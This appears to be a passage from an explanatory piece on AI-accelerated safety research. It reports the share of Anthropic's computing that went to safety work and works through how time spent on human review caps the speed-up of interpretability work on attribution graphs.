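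How companies divide their computing power also matters. The Business Times reports that about 6% of Anthropic's research computing went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because, when work advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work. Automation therefore doesn't seem to have displaced safety research at Anthropic, but the figures don't show how much of that research was interpretability.

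The time people spend checking AI's work may limit the speed-up more than computing power does. In the earlier illustration, a researcher needed three hours for each attribution graph and could explain about 29 prompts between Opus releases. Suppose a person still spends half an hour checking each graph, while AI does the other two and a half hours of work 50 times as fast. Each graph then takes 33 minutes, and the researcher can explain about 156 prompts. Even if the AI's share took no time, the total would be only about 172.
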